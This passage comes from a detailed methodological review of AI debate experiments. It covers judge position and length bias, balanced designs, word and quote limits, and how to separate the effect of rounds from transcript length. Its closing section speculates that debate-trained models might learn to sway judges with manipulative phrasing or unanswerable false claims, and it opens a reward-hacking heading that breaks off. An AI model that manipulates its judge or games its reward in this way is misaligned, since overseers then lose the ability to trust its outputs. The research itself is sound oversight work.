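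The arithmetic supports them for average accuracy. Each of their tasks had 128 questions. If a coin toss sets the order for each question, the share with the correct answer first will typically be within about 4.4 percentage points of half. An imbalance of 4.4 points changes the score of the judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% by about 0.9 points, far less than the standard error of about 4 points for 128 questions. The experimenter can remove the imbalance by choosing exactly 64 questions at random to have the correct answer first.

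The value of a second judgement depends on how often the judge changes its verdict, and the two accuracies don't determine this. The judge might lose 20% of the questions when the correct answer moves to second place and gain none, so that it reverses itself on 20% of them. Or it might lose 40% and gain another 20%, reversing itself on 60%. If *p* is the average accuracy and *f* is the share of questions with a reversal, then averaging both verdicts on each question gives a score with variance

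*p*(1 − *p*) − *f*/4

per question, compared with *p*(1 − *p*) for a single verdict in a random order. (This assumes that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt.) For *p* = 70% and *f* = 20%, the standard error with 128 questions falls from about 4.1 to 3.5 points. Spending the extra 128 judgements on new questions would reduce it to 2.9. A second look at an old question helps more than a new question only if the judge reverses itself on more than 42% of them.

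Khan and colleagues give a different reason for swapping. They warn that without it, a model judge's accuracy could be artificially high, which would make comparisons with people misleading, because people have little position bias. This concern makes sense if the single order always puts the correct answer first, as theirs did, but randomising the order would also have solved that problem. Kenton and colleagues were comparing both orders with a single order that was already balanced on average, so the two groups disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

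Swapping has other advantages. It needs no new debates, which matters when each speech is the best of 16 candidates, and no new questions, which can run out. Khan and colleagues had only 200 questions suitable for their human judges. Swapping also measures the bias more precisely. With 128 questions, randomising estimates the judge's 20-point gap between the two orders with a standard error of about 7.9 points. Swapping the same questions reduces this to 3.5 points if the judge's verdict changes on 20% of them, and to 6.6 points if it changes on 60%.

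A study that uses both orders should not count the two verdicts as separate evidence, because they concern the same question. Kenton and colleagues averaged each pair before calculating their margins of error. In the example with 20% reversals, treating the 256 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points instead of the correct 3.5.

### A balanced design for sequential debates

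In a sequential debate, the experimenter can choose which answer comes first on the judge's form, but no other part of the display order. The study needs to balance both this choice and the speaking order, because the second speaker may have an advantage.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating. The experimenter varies who speaks first, who has the correct answer, and whose answer comes first on the form. Each has two possibilities, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Changing the form doesn't require a new debate, so four debates cover all eight.

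| Debate | Speaks first | Has the correct answer | Alice's answer first on the form | Bob's answer first on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Alice | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
| 2 | Alice | Bob | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| 3 | Bob | Alice | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
| 4 | Bob | Bob | Cell 7 | Cell 8 |

Comparing cells 1, 2, 7 and 8 with the other four shows the effect of speaking order on the honest side. Comparing cells 1, 4, 5 and 8 with the others shows the effect of putting the correct answer first on the form. Comparing cells 1, 2, 5 and 6 with the others shows whether the judge prefers Alice. In each comparison, the other two variables are balanced. If the first answer on the form is always called A, its letter and position change together, and separating them would take 16 cells.

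In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 sequential debates, Alice always spoke first and had the first answer, so the debates filled only cells 1 and 3. Those two cells balance average accuracy but can't separate the order effects. For their sequential debates in 2025, Carro and colleagues changed which model opened instead of swapping the speeches. The judge gave 12 verdicts on each question in that format and 24 in the simultaneous format, where each debate could be shown in both orders.

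When both debaters are copies of the same model and the judge sees no names, exchanging Alice and Bob changes nothing. The eight cells then reduce to four, which need two debates and four judgements per question. The results might look like this.

| | Correct answer first on the form | Correct answer second on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side speaks first | 72% | 60% |
| Honest side speaks second | 84% | 76% |

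Average accuracy is 73%, but reporting only that figure would leave out the effects of order. Accuracy is 14 points higher when the honest side speaks second (80% against 66%) and 10 points higher when its answer is listed first on the form (78% against 68%). The order of answers on the form has a larger effect when the honest side speaks first (12 points) than when it speaks second (8 points).

The experimenter can run each question in just one of the four cells, for example by assigning 128 questions at random, 32 to each cell. This takes only one debate and one verdict per question and keeps the average balanced, but it estimates the two order effects less precisely than running every question in all four cells. Crossing further variables, such as the number of rounds, quickly increases the number of debates and verdicts the full design needs.

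### What balancing does not remove

Balancing the order stops position bias from raising or lowering the average, but it doesn't make the judge less dependent on order. If the judge changes its verdict on a question when the order changes, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% on that question. A judge that does this on 45% of questions can't average more than 77.5%, even if it gets all the others right. A better debater may raise that judge's accuracy less than expected, because the judge decides many questions by position.

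Verdicts that reversed when the order was swapped also tended to be less reliable in the first place. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four model judges' original verdicts agreed with the answer key on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. The paper also shows that a simple classifier can predict reversals before the second judgement, and that it does so better from a judge's internal activations than from the verdict and other outward signs. Researchers might therefore be able to run the second judgement only for doubtful cases.

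Some researchers count a win only when the judge picks the same winner in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule to compare systems that look up documents before answering. The rule prevents position alone from deciding a win, but it also changes what the score means. The judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% is right in both orders on 60% of questions if swapping the order changes its verdict on 20% of them, but on only 40% if swapping changes its verdict on 60%. Neither figure is comparable with the 70% from averaging the two accuracies, so a study that uses the rule should also report how many questions the rule left undecided.

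Many models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to order. To measure how often this happens, the experimenter can repeat some judgements without swapping anything. If 8% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 20% change after a swap, order probably accounts for most of the 12-point difference. But a low rate of change on plain repeats doesn't rule out position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability, yet they had the two largest position biases of the 21 judges.

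## How do word limits and quote budgets change who wins?

Debaters allowed to write more usually win more often, at least when the judges are models from 2023 and 2024. When the judge can't read the source, verified quotations may matter more than length. Researchers know much less about whether a tight or a loose limit makes judges more accurate, because their main comparison of lengths measured wins rather than accuracy.

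### Longer arguments and better arguments

Khan and colleagues ran into this preference for length, known as verbosity bias, while trying to improve their debaters. In one method, a second model criticised a draft speech and the debater rewrote it. The rewritten speeches won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge simply preferred more text.

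Khan and colleagues tested the effect of argument length in a tournament with six debaters. They used three versions each of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The debaters argued over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Elo ratings rose with the number of words, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

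A judge may have a good reason to prefer a 300-word speech, because it has room for more quotations and replies. Higher ratings alone therefore don't prove that judges favor length itself. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for needlessly long answers, describes earlier research that separated the effect of length from that of information and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information.

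To test whether a method improves arguments, an experimenter has to compare speeches of similar length. Suppose a rewritten speech of 200 words beats the 100-word original 60% of the time. If a copy of the original padded to 200 words with filler would also beat the original 60% of the time, the rewriting added nothing except length.

People may also slightly prefer longer arguments. In the first of their two 2022 experiments, Parrish and colleagues measured how much more often judges chose an answer when they could read the arguments. This increase was about 1.2 percentage points larger for each 10 extra words in an argument. At that rate, an 80-word argument would gain about 5 points over a 40-word one. The increase was also 4.2 points larger for each extra snippet of story text. However, the writers chose these lengths themselves, so the longer arguments may also have been better. In the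 second experiment, several judges reported choosing the answer with the more detailed case.

Verbosity bias distorts the judge accuracy a study measures if one side tends to write more. Suppose a judge picks the honest side 75% of the time when the speeches are equally long, and writing more doubles a debater's odds of winning. The judge is then right 86% of the time when the honest side writes more and 60% when the dishonest side does. Measured accuracy is 78% if the honest side writes more in 70% of debates and 68% if it does so in only 30%, although the judge and the quality of the arguments are the same. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so this probably didn't affect their averages.

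### Do current judges still prefer length?

Some recent judges show almost no verbosity bias, and a few models prefer shorter answers. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges for verbosity bias on the MT-Bench benchmark. The highest score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges scored below 0.005. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from this result because they used one set of grading instructions and one measure of length differences.

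The warning seems justified. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), which is separate from Shi and colleagues' study of position bias, reports that Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer of two answers when it was an expanded version of the shorter one, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was missing its end, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. All the judges therefore rewarded extra length when it added something, but Gemini and Llama also rewarded filler.

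Reward models, which score answers during training, differ in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using solutions that a model had rewritten to two to three times their original length. The table shows how often each one preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
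| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa favoured long solutions and the other four scoring models favoured short ones, so a debate designer can't assume that a scoring model will favour longer solutions.

None of these tests used debates. To test a judge for verbosity bias in debates, an experimenter could pad the honest side's speeches with filler in half of the debates and the dishonest side's speeches in the other half. If the padded side wins more often than it did with the original speeches, the judge has this bias.

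### How to hold a model to a word limit

Models don't reliably follow a requested word count. In Khan and colleagues' tests, Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. The researchers therefore asked debaters for 100 words and automatically rejected any argument under 70 or over 150 words. The minimum is useful too, because a judge who favours length would penalise a very short speech.

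The program generated three candidates for every speech it needed, so that enough would be valid. To choose the best of 16 speeches, it generated 48. If fewer than 16 passed the filter, it filled the remaining places with rejected candidates, cutting any overlong ones to the limit and marking them as truncated.

If the cut fell inside a quotation, the program added a closing tag so the words before the cut could still count as a verified quote. This can change what the quote seems to prove. Suppose the cargo-ship story contains the sentence "The gauge read red, as it had since launch." If the program cuts the stowaway side's quotation after "red", the judge sees a verified quote that supports the gas leak.

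Speeches that pass the filter can also differ in length. A 150-word speech is more than twice as long as a 70-word one, and debaters that rewrote their speeches after criticism still tended to write more than the others. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the critic to 150 words and two bullet points. When they allowed five bullet points, the debaters tried to address every one and ignored their own word limit.

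In 2024, Kenton and colleagues set a length limit in the prompt, which told debaters not to exceed 150 words and said that a short paragraph and one quoted passage take about 100. They describe no program that rejected longer speeches. A model that exceeded the limit by 70 words, as Claude sometimes did for Khan and colleagues, would write 220. Overshooting matters little when two copies of one model debate, because both should overshoot by similar amounts. But Kenton and colleagues held a tournament between different models, where a wordier model might have gained an advantage over one that followed the instruction.

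### Quotations with and without arguments

A word limit counts quotes and arguments the same way, but verified quotes can help a judge more. Khan and colleagues compared debates where debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection played the debaters. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone.

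Khan and colleagues explain that a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote, and that a debater that can only quote can't talk the judge into a misleading reading of the passage. They still kept both quotes and arguments in their main experiments because people find that combination more natural to read.

Kenton and colleagues think this result suggests that the high accuracy in story debates comes more from verified quotes than from the arguments about them. They doubt that a person supervising a much more capable system would have a comparable tool. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

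Quotes alone may have an advantage partly because a debater that writes no arguments has room for more quotations. Unless all three versions revealed the same amount of the story, the judge may have benefited from the extra evidence as well as from the absence of arguments. The 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem by showing judges the same snippets with and without arguments, and the arguments made little difference. But those judges could also check a misleading argument against the story.

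Quotes alone also can't settle every question. In the cargo-ship story, a sentence about two meal trays helps the stowaway side only if the judge realises, or someone explains, that the engineer doesn't need both.

### What a quote budget does

Experiments have divided the available space between quotations and arguments in very different ways.

| Study | Limit on a speech | Limit on quotations |
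|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first 2022 experiment | 500 characters of argument | One to three snippets of up to 250 characters each, in addition to the argument |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 750 characters, including quotations | 250 characters |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 70 to 150 words, including quotations | No separate limit |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 150 words, including quotations | No separate limit |

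Writers in the first of these experiments could present more story text than argument, while Michael and colleagues let quotations make up at most a third of a speech. Parrish and colleagues set their limits so that judges could read everything within 90 seconds. Their limit on quotations was less restrictive than it looks, because judges could click a snippet to go to that passage in the story and see what came just before and after it.

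For Michael and colleagues, the quote budget kept the experiment from becoming an ordinary reading test. Without it, debaters could eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge would know as much as they did. With 250 quoted characters per speech, two debaters would need more than 55 rounds to reveal an average story. On average, the human debates revealed 3.5% of the story and the human consultancies 5.8%.

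A budget also forces debaters to choose which passages to quote. In the cargo-ship debate, the stowaway side might have room for the sentence about the trays or the one about the broken gauge, but not both. A good debater picks the passage the other side will find hardest to explain. This makes a quotation more informative, because the judge can assume the debater considered it the best available. The assumption fails with a poor debater, who may leave out the passage that settles the question.

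The budget can also keep a debater from quoting that passage in full, even when the debater knows where it is. If the engineer's confession takes 600 characters, a debater limited to 250 per speech has to cut it or spread it over three speeches. The cut may remove the sentence that gives the rest its meaning, and the judge may end the debate before the third speech.

A limit only has an effect if debaters reach it. Human debaters used 72% of their quote budget on new story text, compared with 25% for GPT-4. Even counting repeated quotations, GPT-4 used only about 40%. A larger budget would probably have made little difference to the GPT-4 debates, where judges complained that they couldn't get the model to produce new quotes. Debaters came closer to the overall character limit, with humans using 88% of it and GPT-4 using 79%. Michael and colleagues had chosen that limit after a pilot in which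 debaters didn't always use all of a longer limit and found it hard to write a coherent argument within a shorter one.

In consultancy, judges learned to direct how the consultant used the quote budget. The team's feedback sessions led to the advice that judges ask for two blocks of text, one from the beginning of the story and one from the end, that together filled the 500-character allowance. Judges could also ask a consultant to extend a quotation by giving its line numbers. A dishonest consultant has less control over what the judge sees if the judge chooses the passages.

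In a training experiment described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan let debaters quote as much of the story as they liked. The amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. Radhakrishnan had planned to penalise long quotations or impose a stricter rule if the debaters started copying out the story. A quote budget may therefore be unnecessary in some setups, although a debater under stronger pressure to win might behave differently.

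### Did the losing side need more room?

Human judges' errors give some idea of whether the honest side loses for lack of space. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 in their final human experiment. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, or roughly 60 cases. The researchers could assign several causes to one verdict, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

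| Contributing cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The correct side chose its quotes poorly | 67% |
| The correct side did not answer its opponent adequately | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily show that the answer was correct | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer was only implicit in the story | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 9% |

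The correct side often missed a quote that would have proved its answer or refuted its opponent, and sometimes used its space to repeat an old quote instead. If choosing better quotes had corrected every verdict in the first row, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 96%. This is an upper limit, because some of those debates had other problems.

Michael and colleagues found the same weakness in skilled human debaters. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

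These figures are a better argument for choosing evidence more carefully than for allowing longer speeches. A debater that repeats a quote already has room for a new one. More space might still help a debater that doesn't know which passage matters, since it is more likely to include the right one if it quotes six passages instead of two. But the judge then has to find that passage among the six, and judges overlooking evidence was already a common problem. Inattentive judges contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates and 38% in Michael and colleagues' human debates.

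### The case for tight limits and the case for loose ones

Tight limits help keep the judge's attention, because a person who judges dozens of debates will skim long ones. Each extra paragraph also gives a dishonest debater another place to hide a weak step. Shorter speeches take less compute to generate, and best-of-N selection multiplies that saving by the number of candidates. If the judge favours length, a strict limit also stops debaters from winning by writing more.

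But equal limits can favor one answer over the other. Kovařík and Carey's pump example showed that one side may need a longer argument, and the same problem can arise within a single speech. In the cargo-ship debate, the leak side needs only eight words to claim that "the second tray is for the night guard". Stories rarely include a sentence saying that someone doesn't exist, so the stowaway side can't quote one to rebut this. It has to quote the crew list, explain that the list is complete and point out that nobody on it stands watch at night. If the limit leaves no room for all this, the false claim may go unrefuted.

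Parrish and colleagues noticed in the arguments from their second experiment that a question usually offers more ways to mislead a reader than to be accurate. Writers defending a correct answer tended to build their case around a few key passages, while those defending a false one used a wider range of tactics, including quoting facts out of context. This suggests that the honest side may need little room to open its case but more to reply, so a designer could allow longer rebuttals than openings.

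In the survey by Khan and colleagues, nine of the 16 human judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Thirteen said they relied mostly on the quotes. A longer argument may help these judges by explaining where in the story each quote comes from.

### Do word limits change accuracy?

Few experiments directly test how word limits affect the judge's accuracy. The tournament with 100, 200 and 300 words measured how often debaters won, not how often the judge was right. Suppose a debater with 300 words faces one with 100 and wins 90% of the time when it has the correct answer and 60% of the time when it has the wrong one. If it has each answer equally often, it wins 75% of debates, while the judge is right in 65%, the average of 90% and 40%. Neither figure shows how accurate the judge would be if both debaters had 100 words, or if both had 300.

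Apart from the training runs that varied the limits on critics, the closest test of length limits comes from an earlier stage of Khan and colleagues' work with human judges. They ran debates with 80 to 110 words per argument and others with 300 to 350, on 32 questions with 578 judgements in total. Across their human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where the judge asked no questions. This suggests that more than tripling the length had no large effect on human judges' accuracy.

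The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The judgements covered both consultancy and debate, so an even split would leave about 145 for each length of debate. The standard error of the difference would then be about 4 percentage points if the judgements were independent, but many concerned the same question, so it would be larger. The questions were about short stories, where one well-chosen quotation can be enough. A loose limit should help most when the true answer takes several steps to explain, and this experiment did not single out such questions.

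## How can the effect of rounds be separated from the effect of longer transcripts?

Adding a round to a debate gives each side a chance to reply, but it also gives the judge more to read. Either change could affect the judge's accuracy. Most experiments that compared short debates with long ones changed both at once, along with several other things, so their results don't isolate the effect of the replies.

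### What changes along with the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues tested debates with up to six rounds and mention no change to their usual limit of 150 words per speech. If the limit stayed the same, the debates with more rounds also allowed more words in total.

| | 1 round | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most words the judge might have to read | 300 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Speeches that can answer the opponent | 0 | 4 | 10 |
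| Drafts generated for best-of-16 selection | 96 | 288 | 576 |

Each speech can also introduce new quotes, so a longer debate may reveal more of the story. And the judge has to remember the earliest evidence while reading the rest.

The instructions to debaters also change with the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues told debaters to open with context for someone who hadn't read the story, to list and attack the opponent's biggest flaws in round 2, and to answer the opponent's criticisms in round 3. Without this advice, debaters often repeated themselves or kept building their own case. In a one-round debate, debaters therefore have neither the instruction nor the opportunity to criticise each other. In a six-round debate, the advice for round 3 also applies to rounds 4, 5 and 6, so only round 2 has an explicit instruction to attack. Accuracy might stay flat in long debates partly for this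 reason.

Kenton and colleagues used the same sequence of advice in 2024 and also told debaters not to end a speech with a summary "because more debate rounds will follow". The only first-round prompt in their appendix includes this warning, and there is no separate version for one-round debates. If the one-round debaters received that prompt, they were told to expect another turn when there wasn't one. In the cargo-ship debate, the stowaway side might have saved its point about the broken gauge for round 2.

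Such a mistake would weaken the one-round debates and make extra rounds look more useful than they are. It probably doesn't explain the result of Kenton and colleagues, who found no benefit from extra rounds. Experimenters can still avoid it by telling one-round debaters that they have a single speech and should use it both to make their case and to attack the opposing answer.

### The 900-word rule

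Khan and colleagues capped three-round transcripts at 900 words in both debate and consultancy by allowing a consultant 300 words per speech and each debater 150. This gave the consultant 900 words to defend one answer and each debater 450. Limiting the consultant to 150 words per speech would give each speaker the same space but halve the consultancy transcript. No limit can equalise both transcript length and words per speaker, because a debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one.

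The researchers introduced the consultant's double allowance in December 2023, in a trial with 16 questions and 318 human judgements, to check whether debate was beating consultancy only because its transcripts were longer. Debate still won, as it did in all their human experiments that compared the two, so longer transcripts don't explain its lead. The double allowance might explain part of it, because a dishonest consultant has more room to mislead and faces no opponent.

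The rule doesn't help with comparing different numbers of rounds. For that, the experimenter needs a design that changes fewer things at once.

### Designs that separate the causes

| Design | What it keeps equal | What it measures | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 900 words into 1, 3 or 6 rounds | Maximum total text | The effect of dividing the same text into turns | Replies, shorter speeches, more computation |
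| Judge the same debate after each round | All speeches up to that point | The effect of the next round as a whole | Replies, extra words, extra quotes |
| Add speeches written without seeing the opponent's | The openings | The effect of extra text without a reply | Extra words, extra quotes, more computation |
| Replace rebuttals with new, independent openings | Total text and number of speeches | Whether a reply helps more than a fresh attempt | Seeing the opponent's speech and seeing one's own side's |

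One way is to fix the total length of the transcript. With a total of 900 words, each speech can have 450 words in a one-round debate, 150 in a three-round debate and 75 in a six-round debate. If the debaters speak simultaneously, the number of words written after seeing an opposing speech is 0 with one round, 600 with three and 750 with six. Going from one round to three therefore mainly adds replies, while going from three to six adds only 150 words of reply and halves the length of every speech. Khan and colleagues told their debaters that a short paragraph and one quote take about 100 words, which wouldn't fit in a 75-word speech. If accuracy fell at six rounds, the shorter speeches could be the reason.

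Experimenters can learn more by varying the total length as well as the number of rounds. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time after one round with 300 words in total, 66% after one round with 900 words, and 70% after three rounds with 900 words. Lengthening the text lowers accuracy by four points, and dividing the longer text into three rounds raises it by four. Comparing only the first and last conditions would suggest that rounds make no difference, because the two effects cancel out.

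The experimenter can also generate one six-round debate per question and show the judge only the first round, then the first two rounds, and so on. Every version contains the same opening speeches, so a lucky quote in the opening can't favour one length. This makes small effects easier to detect. With 128 questions and 75% accuracy, the difference in accuracy between two independent sets of verdicts has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points. If the judge changes its verdict on only 6% of questions after reading another round, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points.

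This design measures what a round adds to a debate that was planned to continue. Debaters who know they have six turns may hold evidence back, so the first round of a long debate can be worse than a debate planned for one round. With human judges, the experimenter should also show transcripts of different lengths to different people, because someone who has already answered after round 1, as the judges did in the second 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues, may be reluctant to change their answer.

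Elasky and colleagues compared a judge that saw only a proposed solution with one that also read the proposer's defence of it. No critic took part in either case, so the defence added text but no reply to an opponent. They also compared the critic's opening with a full debate, using the same solutions throughout. The table shows macro-F1 on programming tasks with Qwen3.5-122B as the debater. The researchers repeated the judging on the same transcripts with a larger judge and with a simpler judge prompt.

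| Judge | Judge's prompt | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The proposer's defence raised the score by up to three points, while the critic's opening raised it by 5 to 19 points over the solution alone, so extra text can't account for most of the critic's effect on these tasks. The later speeches of a full debate added nothing even with the larger judge, so the smaller judge's limited ability to follow a long transcript probably doesn't explain that result.

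The table also shows that the judge's instructions can create an apparent effect of length. With the original prompt, Qwen3.5-35B scored 1.3 points lower after the full debate than after the critic's opening. Elasky and colleagues examined solutions that both debaters considered correct, but that the judge accepted after the opening and rejected after the full debate. The judge had often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic errors. The original prompt told it to be sceptical and to work through an example itself. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed these instructions, but it was small enough to have been noise.

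In a consultancy, all the extra words argue for one answer. A more balanced test would have both debaters write a second speech without seeing the other's opening. In the cargo-ship debate, the stowaway side could add another quote about the engineer, but it couldn't respond to the leak side's mention of the gauge. Comparing this debate with an ordinary two-round one would come closest to isolating the effect of replying, since both have the same number of speeches, the same word limit and similar computation. Both versions would need the same instruction, such as "argue against the opposing answer", or the test would also measure the effect of different instructions.

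Another round gives each side another chance to find good evidence, as well as a chance to rebut. To test whether the extra chance to find evidence is what helps, an experimenter could replace the rebuttals with second openings, written by new copies of the debaters that haven't read the debate so far. Debaters often missed decisive quotes in Khan and colleagues' debates, and a new copy might find one that the first copy missed. It might also repeat the first copy's evidence, since it doesn't know what the judge has already seen.

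Elasky and colleagues ran a related experiment in which two consultants, both copies of the same model, each solved a programming task and defended their solution without seeing the other's work. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 went from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a change that was not significant. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, it fell significantly, from 0.694 to 0.638. Doubling the number of speakers and the computation therefore did not substitute for a critic. But the second consultant defended its own solution instead of examining the first one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second independent critique would work as well as a rebuttal.

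A debate can have more rounds without giving the judge more to read. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theoretical model, the judge inspects only a few bits of the transcript, however long it is. An experimenter could imitate this by letting the debaters argue for six rounds and showing the judge only the last one. The judge would then read as many words as in a one-round debate, though the final speeches would have to make sense without the earlier ones.

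### Equal limits don't guarantee equal use

All of these designs limit how much the debaters may write, but debaters may not use the whole allowance. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave three methods the same maximum of 960 generated tokens per question. In the first method, a model answered directly. In the second, it answered three times and the researchers took the majority answer. In the third, two copies of the model debated for three rounds and a moderator gave the final answer. (The debaters could change their minds, so this was closer to a panel discussion than to a debate before a weaker judge.)

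The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires combining several facts.

| Method | Model calls | Input tokens (approximate) | Median output tokens | Share of the 960-token limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 2,000 | 9 | 1% | 39.7% |
| Three votes | 3 | 6,000 | 26 | 3% | 40.3% |
| Debate | 7 | 14,000 | 518 | 54% | 43.7% |

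Debate had the highest accuracy but produced about 20 times as much text as voting. It also used more than twice as much input, because the model had to reread the source passages for every speech. Hu and colleagues point out that they equalised the opportunity to write, not the amount written, so the extra text could explain debate's lead. However, more text did not always bring higher accuracy. With Ministral 3 8B, debate again produced far more text than voting but was less accurate, at 47.0% against 49.0%.

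Within a debate, the debaters also used about 85% of the words allowed for rebuttals but only about 15% of those allowed for closing speeches. In an experiment with a fixed total of 900 words, debaters might similarly use only half of a single 450-word limit but fill six 75-word speeches, which would make the six-round debate longer. Khan and colleagues' minimum of 70 words per speech reduces this problem, but their limits still allow a three-round transcript to range from 420 to 900 words. A study should therefore report how many words and new quotes the judge received.

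Comparing debates that happened to end up the same length isn't enough to separate the two effects. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, debates that reached a wrong answer had a median of 547 tokens, compared with 475 for those that reached a correct one. Hard questions may have caused both the extra text and the errors. If so, selecting debates by length would also select questions by difficulty, which is the same problem that arises when judges decide when to stop.

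### How best-of-N complicates the comparison

When Khan and colleagues used best-of-N in simultaneous debates, the opponent's real speech didn't exist yet, so the scoring model estimated each candidate speech's chance of winning against a dummy speech: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

Almost any competent speech beats this opponent. In one of the paper's examples, two candidate speeches about a suspected con man score 99.98% and 95.4%. The first wins, but the scores measure only how convincing each speech is when nobody answers it. A real opponent might have an easy reply to the first speech and none to the second.

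The problem is worst in a one-round debate, where the scoring model is given none of the opponent's speeches. From round 2 onwards, it is given the opponent's earlier speeches and can favour a candidate that answers them. Three-round debates therefore have better informed selection than one-round debates, as well as more rounds. Like the warning about later rounds, this should favour the longer debates.

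When best-of-N is used in a sequential debate, the second speaker's candidate speeches could be compared with the opponent's real speech, while the first speaker's could only be compared with a dummy speech. This could create or enlarge a second-speaker advantage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) avoided this by turning off best-of-N when they compared simultaneous and sequential debates. In their main experiments, they used no dummy speech and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the most persuasive of four candidates. They considered comparing the candidates with one another more principled, but the model still had to choose without knowing the opponent's next speech.

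A better-informed method would score every candidate against every candidate the opponent might use. With 16 candidates on each side, this takes 256 comparisons per round, compared with 32 scores when each candidate faces the dummy. If the aim is only to measure the effect of rounds, turning best-of-N off takes less compute, but it makes the debaters less persuasive, and they may make less use of the extra rounds.

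### Which findings about rounds hold up?

The result from Elasky and colleagues is the most secure. On programming and logic tasks, in the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in at least 94% of cases. If replies had helped a lot and the longer text had hurt just as much, average accuracy would have stayed level, but many verdicts would have changed in both directions. Because at most 6% changed, any such gain and loss could have been no larger than about three points each, so the later speeches made little difference on these tasks.

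Kenton and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, found that adding rounds in the usual way didn't measurably improve average accuracy, even though the extra rounds came with more words, more computation and explicit instructions to criticise. But because these comparisons use averages, replies could have helped while longer transcripts hurt.

The longer debates did cause GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline after round 2, but it is unknown why. If the length of the text caused the decline, it should disappear when the total is fixed at 900 words. The improvement in consultancy could also have several causes, since each extra round added a question from the judge, up to 300 words and possibly new quotes. Khan and colleagues credit the questions, but didn't test consultancies with the extra speeches and no questions.

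Among the studies with human judges, the second 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues best separates the effect of new evidence from that of new arguments. Judges improved about as much with only the new snippets as they did with the counter-arguments too, so the counter-arguments added little. The human debates run by Michael and colleagues can't separate the two effects, because each round brought new quotations along with the replies, and the judge might have learned just as much from the quotations alone.

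## Do the effects change when models are trained by debate?

Most of the results so far come from models that were prompted to debate but not trained to. Training could reverse these results, because it gives a model thousands of attempts to persuade the same judge and reinforces whatever wins. A trained debater may learn to answer criticism well, which would make later rounds more useful. It may also learn which phrases sway the judge, and extra rounds would give it more chances to use them. Speaking order could matter more, since a trained debater might learn to save its boldest false claim for a speech its opponent can't answer.

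Few experiments have tested whether the effects change when models are trained by debate. In the most informative one, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model with one, two and three speeches per debate and limited the length of critiques and rebuttals.

### Reward hacking and how to measure it

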